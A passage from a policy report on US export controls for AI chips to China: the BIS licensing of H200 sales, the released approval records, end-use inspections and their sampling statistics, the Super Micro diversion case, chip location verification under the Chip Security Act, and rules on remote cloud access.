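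*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also points out that officials can measure computing power objectively before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic would rather set limits by testing finished models, among other measures, with independent evaluators who have access to the laboratories. That may work for companies that agree to let evaluators in. But BIS has to decide on a shipment before the buyer has trained anything on the chips, so it has no model to test.

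*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* answers the objection about efficiency by arguing that everybody's methods improve, so those with more computing power will very likely stay ahead of those with less, even as both become more capable. This is a good defence of the January 2026 cap if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but a much weaker one if the aim is to stop a foreign military from designing better missiles, because a model that can do that work remains useful even when the United States has a better one.

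Chip limits might also slow the progress that wears them down, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If a developer's research computing is cut to a tenth and its staff stays the same, its progress falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of the former rate. It would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the difference. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of research computing favours rules that restrict it. Spending figures also suggest that the final training run is a small part of what a leading developer needs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026,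 against $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers serving customers as well as research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reaches the less encouraging conclusion that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The researchers catalogued past innovations, estimated the computing each had required, and asked how many a developer could still have made under various caps. They expect US export controls on rival states to have similarly limited effects. However, a catalogue of successes may understate the value of chips, because it omits the failed ideas a small laboratory would have had to test before making a discovery, and how long that would have taken with few chips. Tadepalli's exponents are also only assumptions about a leading American company, and are of little use for judging a customer that can copy published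 methods. A chip limit restricts how many models such a customer can train and how many users it can serve, but how fast its methods improve depends on other people's work.

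## Deciding applications, and the record of H200 licences for China

Once an exporter has told BIS who its buyer is, what the buyer will do and how many chips it wants, several government departments have to agree on an answer. President Bill Clinton set the procedure for settling their disagreements in a 1995 executive order, and the EAR still follow it.

### From filing to decision

BIS registers the application and refers it to the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. The departments agree on most applications. When they disagree, the case can move up through three committees, on which Commerce and the other three departments all sit, and finally to the President.

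| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Each department separately | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
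| Final appeal | The President | 5 to appeal | 90 |

Officials must decide the application or send it to the President within 90 days. But the 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for certain things, such as a foreign government's assurances or an official visit to the buyer, so a difficult case can take much longer.

The chair of the Operating Committee hears the other departments and then decides without a vote, so Commerce can approve a sale that Defense opposes. Defense then has five days to appeal, and the appeal must come from an official in a post that requires Senate confirmation. A Pentagon analyst who has doubts about a cloud company in Chengdu therefore has to persuade such an official to appeal, and the official then has to win votes from other departments.

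The stated licensing policy affects whether the exporter or an objecting official has to make the case. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter must give officials a reason to make an exception, and an official who wants to refuse need only cite the policy. Under case-by-case review, an official who objects has to find a problem with the particular buyer, use or quantity. An exporter that cannot make the certifications in the January 2026 rule still faces the presumption of denial.

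The location of the data centre also matters, because the presumption of denial remains for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An exporter could therefore get case-by-case review for chips going to a Beijing company's data centre in Beijing, but not for chips going to the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

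### The records released in November 2026

Outsiders can rarely see how officials apply these policies, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential. BIS gives them to congressional committees on request, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that Congress had a confidential list of the H200 applications. On 19 November the committee used a power under the Act to publish records of this kind.

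Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China and BIS had approved 879,868, according to a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 that J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes. BIS had therefore approved about 26% of the chips sought. The approvals cover 21 applications for NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X between December 2025 and May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the same totals in rounded form.

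| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries (games, messaging and cloud) | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba (online retail and cloud) | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu (search) | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

In under six months, BIS approved nearly 18 times as many chips for China as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Malaysia for three years, though China is a much bigger country. If Tencent received 150,000 H200s and ran them as one cluster at 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days.

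On 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump's announcement and 25 days before BIS changed its policy, NVIDIA applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. Even if all of Tencent's approved chips came from this application, they made up a third of the number requested.

The records stop in May. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to gain approval. BIS has therefore probably approved more than 879,868 chips since December 2025.

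### The Pentagon's list

All four companies named in the table are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or about 31% of the total.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law reporting that some approved buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, but it does not name those buyers. Tencent cannot be one of them, because the Pentagon had already listed it in January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the January 2025 version, so any of the three may have been added after approval. If officials approved Alibaba before the Pentagon listed it, they did not ignore a published designation, though they may still have had the evidence that later led to it.

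Congress intended this list mainly to keep the companies on it out of Pentagon contracts, and being listed does not create a licence requirement. BIS restricts exports through two lists of its own, the Entity List and the Military End-User List. It could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its own rule, provided it accepted the certification that the chips would have no military use. But the Defense Department, which compiles the list of military companies, also reviews licence applications. Its officials had already publicly called Tencent a military company when the application for 445,000 chips arrived, and the published figures do not show whether they objected.

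### Approved, shipped and used

An approval allows a shipment but does not require one. The released records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. The later evidence comes from different people and measures different things.

| Stage | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Approved | 879,868 chips by 11 May 2026 |
| Exported | None of these by 11 May; "very few" H200s by 14 July, according to Kessler |
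| Sold | $2.4 billion of H200 and related chips in the quarter NVIDIA reported on 17 November |
| Admitted to mainland China | An unknown number, with stocks building up in Hong Kong |
| In use | No published count |

In his July testimony, Kessler counted Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Shipments must have grown substantially after that. NVIDIA has not published the price it charges in China, but at an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion in revenue would equal 80,000 chips, about 9% of the number approved by May. The true number could be well above or below that, because the revenue figure also includes related products and the price is a guess.

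Even these chips may not have reached the companies that ordered them, because China's government has to authorise the imports and held approvals back. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in early November. Under US export controls, a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as exported to China, even though no mainland customer is using it. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, also blamed Beijing's import policy for the low sales. So in 2026 the Chinese government seems to have limited the supply of licensed H200s more tightly than BIS did.

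On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was running NVIDIA temporarily after Jensen Huang resigned, told investors that the company had stopped sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. This was NVIDIA's decision and does not cancel the licences, so NVIDIA could resume sales before the licences expire if Beijing opened its market and BIS left them in force.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that alleged military companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. But the 31% figure is a share of approvals, not deliveries. Nobody has published how the shipped chips were divided among the buyers, so Tencent might have received most of them or none.

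### Who rated the risk of diversion "low"

The committee also found that NVIDIA and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, including several that named New Matrix or Maginfra, the two companies whose registered offices reporters later found empty. J News Network adds that Aivres, the former Californian arm of the blacklisted server maker Inspur, appeared on multiple NVIDIA applications.

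NVIDIA and AMD probably rated their own customers, though this is not certain. Inquisitr reports that the rating was part of the applications, which exporters write. None of the certifications in the January 2026 rule is a rating of diversion risk, so either the companies volunteered one, officials asked for it separately, or a BIS official added it when processing the file. The committee's press release does not mention the rating.

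If the companies supplied the ratings, the uniform result is unsurprising. A company that thought a buyer likely to divert its chips would have good reason not to apply, and one that applied anyway would be unlikely to report its doubts. The committee's finding would then be evidence of how candid or careful the exporters were, and the criticism of BIS would depend on whether its staff checked the ratings and ever changed one. If officials supplied the ratings, the finding is much worse for BIS, because its reviewers would have found no difference in risk between BYD, a globally known carmaker, and New Matrix.

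In either case, a rating that was the same for every buyer could not have told a busy official which file to read first.

### Pressure to approve

On the day the committee released its records, Stanciuc summarised The Information's investigation, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

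This would not necessarily have broken the rules, since the chair of the Operating Committee may decide against another department. An appeal would have shown that the objections were serious, but Stanciuc mentions no appeal. The objecting departments may have thought the cases too minor to appeal, or their senior appointees may have been unwilling to oppose a policy that the President himself had announced. The appeal system depends on assistant secretaries sometimes challenging Commerce, which is harder when they know what the White House wants.

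The account relies on anonymous sources, who may have disagreed with the policy. It concerns "recent months" as of November, so it may describe decisions made after the May records. But it raises doubt about whether staff conducting case-by-case reviews were free to reject applications, which the approval figures cannot settle.

A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The statement about consultation does not contradict The Information's report, because Commerce can consult a department and then overrule it. The Commerce Department also defended the January rule's security requirements as significant.

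Exporters had also been pressing for approvals. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, led the company's campaign to sell more chips to China. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Companies are entitled to lobby, and frequent contact does not prove that officials lowered their standards for any buyer.

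### Is one approval in four lax?

In its defence, NVIDIA said that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS had granted all 21 approvals in the records by 11 May, five months after the President's announcement, so NVIDIA must be counting later applications or its own preparations. AMD said that it complies with US export law.

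Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, considered the number of approvals modest. He told CNBC that "there was a process in place" and that officials seemed to have approved about one chip in four.

The proportion shows that BIS refused, reduced or had yet to decide most of what companies asked for. But it is a poor measure of how carefully officials examined the buyers, because BIS also had to apply the cap of one chip for China for every two shipped to American customers. To send China all 3.44 million chips requested, NVIDIA and AMD would first have had to ship about 6.9 million of the same models in the United States, compared with about 1.8 million for the approved quantity. BIS may therefore have had to turn down many of the chips even if it trusted every buyer.

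Applicants also choose how much to ask for. If NVIDIA expected officials to cut its request for Tencent, it had a reason to ask for more. If several suppliers applied to serve the same buyer, the total would count that buyer's demand more than once. If the companies had asked for twice as many chips and received the same number, the approval rate would have fallen to 13%, even with officials no stricter than before.

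Approval rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured by number of applications or by value. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved 2,641 of them, or 67%, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The approved applications were worth $335 billion and the rest $545 billion, so BIS approved 38% by value. The H200 figure of 26% counts chips, so it is closer to the measure by value. It is lower than 38%, but this does not show that BIS became more careful, because the earlier applications covered many kinds of goods.

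The critics are more concerned about who got the licences. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies" and said he suspected they were smuggling fronts. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, said that BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". McGuire questioned whether Commerce had done any serious national security review before approving sales to companies on the Pentagon's list.

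McGuire's objection is strong in Tencent's case, since the Pentagon had named the company nearly a year before NVIDIA applied, but it does not show that there was no review. Officials may have examined Tencent closely and decided that a huge consumer business would use the chips for games, advertising and chatbots, or that the commercial benefit outweighed the risk. Tencent is at least a real company with well-known products, large data centres and a great deal to lose. For New Matrix and Maginfra, it is unclear whether officials established even the basic facts about the buyer, and a low overall approval rate does not show that they did.

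Both sides could make a better case with the licence files. For each approved buyer, these should contain the exporter's certifications, the other departments' recommendations and BIS's conditions. A refusal because a buyer could not explain how it would use the chips would support Rasgon, while an approval despite an unanswered objection from Defense would support McGuire.

### Testimony in December 2026

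Huang had returned as chief executive by 1 December, when two House panels questioned him under oath for about twelve hours. The panels have since released a 253-page record of the interview. They counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

Much of the questioning concerned the smuggling of chips that BIS never licensed for China, but it also bears on the licences, because NVIDIA wrote the applications and made the certifications in them. Meeks said that Huang had told the lawmakers Teter was in charge of export compliance, but that Teter, questioned under oath the next day, said it "really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge. ChinaTechNews' *WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026) reports that Mast compared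 the company's controls to those of a maker of video-game chips.

These are politicians' summaries of closed interviews, and a large company can spread compliance work across several departments without neglecting it. But BIS relies on exporters to check what their buyers say, and if Meeks is right, no senior person at NVIDIA was responsible for deciding that New Matrix was a sound customer. According to CBS, the executive Huang named was also leading the effort to sell more chips to China.

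Huang acknowledged that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China but said in his defence that the company did not know, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*, quotes a Republican committee chair accusing him of "willful blindness". The phrase is close to the EAR's test of wilful avoidance, but the chair's accusation is not a legal finding.

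The letters that the Commerce Department sent to NVIDIA may settle the point better than Huang's memory can. A Republican senator has demanded them, and they would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. If a letter named a customer and described the suspected diversion, NVIDIA would find it hard to claim afterwards that it did not know about that customer. The letter would also show what Commerce knew while it was deciding how far to trust NVIDIA's account of its buyers in China.

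## Checking chips after delivery

Officials decide whether to license a sale to Selasih Compute largely from paperwork, but they can inspect the chips after delivery. An end-use check is an official visit or inquiry to confirm who has the goods and how they are using them. BIS calls it a pre-licence check if it happens before shipment and a post-shipment verification if it happens afterwards.

### Who visits and what they compare

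Two groups of BIS staff share the work, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) explains. Export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments and buyers. Export control officers then visit the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended.

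At Selasih, an officer could check the company's name and address, and the number, model and serial numbers of the chips, against the licence and the exporter's shipping records. That might take a day. Confirming that half the chips analyse X-rays would take much longer, because the officer would need to see job records, contracts and perhaps the software, and know enough to recognise a fake.

Some of the people who carry out these checks do not work for BIS. In a 2025 review of firearms exports, the congressional watchdog GAO found that staff of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, carried out some checks without BIS guidance. BIS therefore could not be sure that they were qualified or impartial. The concern about impartiality is fair, since the International Trade Administration's main job is to promote American exports.

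After the visit, a specialist recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and BIS takes no further action. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion, and the specialist should open an investigative lead. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate or had disappeared.

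BIS should put a company with an unverified result on an internal watch list so that later applications get a closer look, though it does not treat the result as proof of diversion. It can also put the company on its public Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions to supply that company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence.

### Permission from the host government

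An American officer can inspect a data centre in Johor only if Selasih lets the officer in and Malaysia's government does not block the visit. BIS can make the company's consent a condition of approval, as it did for validated end users, but the company cannot consent for its government.

Under a 2004 understanding between the United States and China, American officers arrange their visits through China's commerce ministry, whose officials can accompany them, so surprise visits are impossible in practice. In October 2022 BIS set deadlines to put pressure on governments that delay checks. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on the Unverified List, and after 60 more days it would begin the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

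The number of checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the fiscal year before that policy to 238 in the year after, then fell to 174. The threat may have led China to allow more checks, but China also abandoned its pandemic restrictions in late 2022, which would have made visits easier anyway. Licence conditions are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether BIS has secured better terms for visiting the Chinese companies it approved to buy H200s.

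### How many checks BIS can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 took place after shipment and 54 before. The total covers everything BIS controls, from firearms to aircraft parts, and BIS does not say how many checks involved AI chips.

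Export control officers posted at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. BIS did not publish the number of officers. If there were a dozen, in line with its postings in earlier years, each did about 135 checks a year, in addition to traveling and writing reports. BIS has asked for money to post another 40 officers abroad in fiscal 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq. They would greatly increase its capacity for checks, but the request does not guarantee that they will be posted.

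BIS processed roughly 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so the 54 pre-licence checks amount to about one visit for every 565 applications. A buyer like New Matrix, whose registered address turned out to be an unfinished building, could easily get a licence without a visit, although BIS has not said whether anyone visited New Matrix.

The inspector general counted 642 approved post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, against 9.35 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes the programme look weaker than it is, because most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need checking, and the specialists choose the riskiest shipments.

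More worryingly, the auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's tracking system, and 23 of those had never taken place. The other 76 had passed the deadline for submitting results, which is five or ten days depending on the outcome, and half of them had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists failed to open investigative leads after five checks and left Chinese parties off the watch list after 13. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the tracking system cannot send reminders.

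The 23 shipments that nobody checked were worth $1.75 million in total, so they cannot have included a large order of AI servers. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, pointing out that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. Even so, an officer's visit to a suspicious buyer achieves little if nobody reads the result.

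### How many chips to count

An officer who visits a large site cannot read every serial number, and with good sampling does not have to. Suppose that a share m of the delivered chips is missing and the officer picks n chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − m of landing on a chip that is present, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

To reach 95%, the officer needs the smallest n for which (1 − m)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

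| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When a site holds far more chips than the sample, its size hardly affects how many the officer must check. A sample of 59 chips is enough to detect a 5% loss whether the customer holds 10,000 or 400,000. At a smaller site, the officer can check somewhat fewer chips than the formula gives. If 10 of Selasih's 1,000 chips were missing, a sample of 258 would be enough.

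The officer has to draw the sample from the exporter's list of delivered serial numbers and then ask to see those chips. A sample drawn from the racks could not reveal missing chips, because it would include only chips that are there.

Anyone diverting H200s would probably take whole servers, each holding eight chips, which complicates the calculation. Suppose that 6 of Selasih's 125 servers are missing, and an officer picks 8 servers and reads all 64 chips that should be in them. Those chips amount to only eight independent picks, even though 64 is more than 59, so the chance of finding a gap is about one in three. For a 95% chance, the officer would have to look for 49 servers.

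The calculation also fails if the customer can influence which chips the officer inspects. If Selasih persuades the officer to inspect only the first hall and the missing servers belonged in the second, the officer will find nothing missing, however many chips the sample includes. Advance notice also makes the inspection less reliable, because it gives a customer time to bring machines back or borrow some.

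Substitutes are worse. Let q be the probability that the officer accepts a substitute as the real chip. If the customer has replaced every missing chip, then:

P = 1 − [1 − m × (1 − q)]ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss. That chance falls to 26% if the customer replaces the missing chips with substitutes that pass inspection nine times out of ten. If the substitutes always pass, the chance is zero, even if every real chip has left the country.

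### The Super Micro case

American prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro used this kind of deception. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers in its own name and send them on to China, and false documents presented that company as the end user.

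Each man faced three conspiracy charges. The charge of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. The other two, conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, carry up to five years each.

The Justice Department says that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025. It has not published a total, which may be much larger. News reports often describe the case as a $2.5 billion diversion, but that figure is what the Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025.

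The defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas placed where the real servers should have been. The manufacturer's own auditors visited in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer later inspected some of the same replicas. The department does not say whether either visit led to a favourable report, or what first made investigators suspicious. The $510 million worth of servers had left three months before the August visit, so even a perfect inspection then would have been too late to stop them leaving.

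Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including a further charge of conspiring to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The indictment also accuses him of lying to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

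Taiwan brought a related case in August 2026 against nine people who allegedly helped forge documents. They include a senior NVIDIA manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the allegations are true, an inspector who phoned to confirm the paperwork might have spoken to someone who was helping to falsify it.

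To detect replicas that have convincing labels but cannot compute, an inspector could have the servers switched on and have each chip sign a fresh random number with a secret key stored inside it. NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips can do this. The manufacturer's records would show whether each signature came from a chip it delivered. Inspectors can also run this test over a network, without a visit.

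### Timing a signal

Suppose that a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to one of Selasih's H200s in Johor. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

distance in km ≤ 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so this chip is not in China.

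Real signals are slower than this. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. But these delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

A slow reply is much less informative. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, a range that includes Beijing, but a congested network could cause the same delay for a chip in Johor. The sensible response is to try again at a quieter time, and to send an officer if the replies stay slow. Getting no reply is just as ambiguous, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or in storage waiting for repair.

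The method also needs a trusted server close to the chip. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a server in the same city would have to receive a reply within little more than a millisecond to rule China out. Timing would not reveal that Selasih had moved its machines across town, which could breach its licence. The key must also stay inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a different machine.

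NVIDIA already sells the hardware for signing, and in December 2025 it announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to monitor their chips across data centres, and it can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The tool would help an honest company keep track of its own chips, but a smuggler could presumably leave it switched off.

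### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some form of verification compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. On 8 December 2026, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

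Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out detailed terms in June, which negotiators may have changed since. Within a year of the Act becoming law, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and the definition includes these:

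| Mechanism | What it would establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the site | The chips were there on the day | Advance notice and substitutes |
| Periodic attestations, normally by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips | The operator can account for every chip | Little use where the customer runs its own data centre |
| Timed signals from a trusted server | Each chip that replies is within a certain distance | Slow or missing replies, and poor precision near borders |

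Under the June text, Commerce could accept audits and never require a signal, although John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Selasih might then get a visit every year on an agreed date, and replicas are best suited to defeating that kind of check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point about the word "periodic". Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her argument that inspections must be random or at very short notice follows from the sampling formula.

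Rehman also traces how the deadlines slipped. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the committee's March 2026 version gave it a year. The June text also loosened a reporting duty. In the March version, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, but in the June text the rule only "may" require this. Without such reports, BIS might never learn about the chips that stopped responding, which are the ones it most needs to visit.

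### Objections and replies

The chip industry doubts that tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible, but the basic measurement doesn't require exotic technology. Doing it reliably across millions of chips and many countries' networks is harder, and nobody has published results at that scale.

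NVIDIA's slogan on security is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill explicitly forbids such things. That overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban, and it would not limit any powers Commerce has under other laws.

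NVIDIA's objection is still much stronger against a kill switch than against a chip that signs a number, though software that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe. Under the June text, Commerce must study new vulnerabilities before it requires more advanced mechanisms.

The official cost estimate is small, but it leaves out what companies would spend on building and running the mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, enough for ten more employees. It puts the cost to companies below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only giving Commerce information on request. The office left out the spending on mechanisms because the law that governs these estimates does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

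Companies also worry that foreign customers will prefer chips that do not report their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that BIS could approve more exports if it could tell where the chips were. Under the June text, Commerce may recommend looser controls for chips with verification, and it can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Whether verification would raise or lower exports overall depends on how many sales BIS now refuses only because it fears smuggling, and BIS does not publish its reasons for refusing licenses.

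The last objection is privacy. Supporters are right that the timed signal itself does not let a government watch what a customer is doing. It carries a number and a signature and gives a rough distance. But another provision in the June text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and require companies to supply that information. A customer such as a hospital might reasonably ask who could see that record.

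The signal reveals only a chip's location, which makes it acceptable to a hospital but means BIS can't use it to tell who is using the chip. If Selasih rents half of its 1,000 H200s to the Beijing client, all 1,000 will still reply from Johor in 5 milliseconds.

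## Controlling remote and shared access

A chip licence treats the customer as one party, but when the chips are rented out, several parties share that role. When Selasih Compute rents out half its H200s, a leasing company may own the servers while Selasih operates them. A reseller may rent all 500 chips and sublet them in smaller lots. The final tenant chooses which programs to run, and its own customers may receive the results. Selasih knows who pays it but may know little about anyone further down the chain.

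The tenant needs only a login to use the chips. It uploads its data and programs, runs them for as long as it has paid for, and downloads the results, including the weights of any model it has trained. It can keep those files after the lease ends, while the chips stay in Johor.

### Why the older rules seldom applied

The EAR govern the movement of goods, software and technology, and a cloud customer who logs in from Beijing receives none of these. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, years before data centres used H200 chips.

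Whether an exporter needed a licence depended largely on who owned the data centre. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* dates the headquarters test to November 2023. A data centre owned by a Malaysian family passed the test, even if every tenant was Chinese.

There were partial exceptions. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that an exporter could need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for military or weapons uses on behalf of Chinese companies. BIS's abandoned *AI Diffusion Rule* would have made it a red flag to rent computing to a Chinese company for training certain advanced models. BIS could also attach conditions about tenants to any licence it granted, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that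 BIS often required customer checks much like those in the abandoned rule. But these conditions did not apply to operators that needed no licence.

### Three tenants abroad

Megaspeed is the best-known company to have rented out chips in this way, but reporters have documented other arrangements. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases and planned to carry the finished model home. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre, through a newly registered Malaysian company with three local directors. If each server held eight chips as powerful as the H200, the employer had rented about 2,400 chips.

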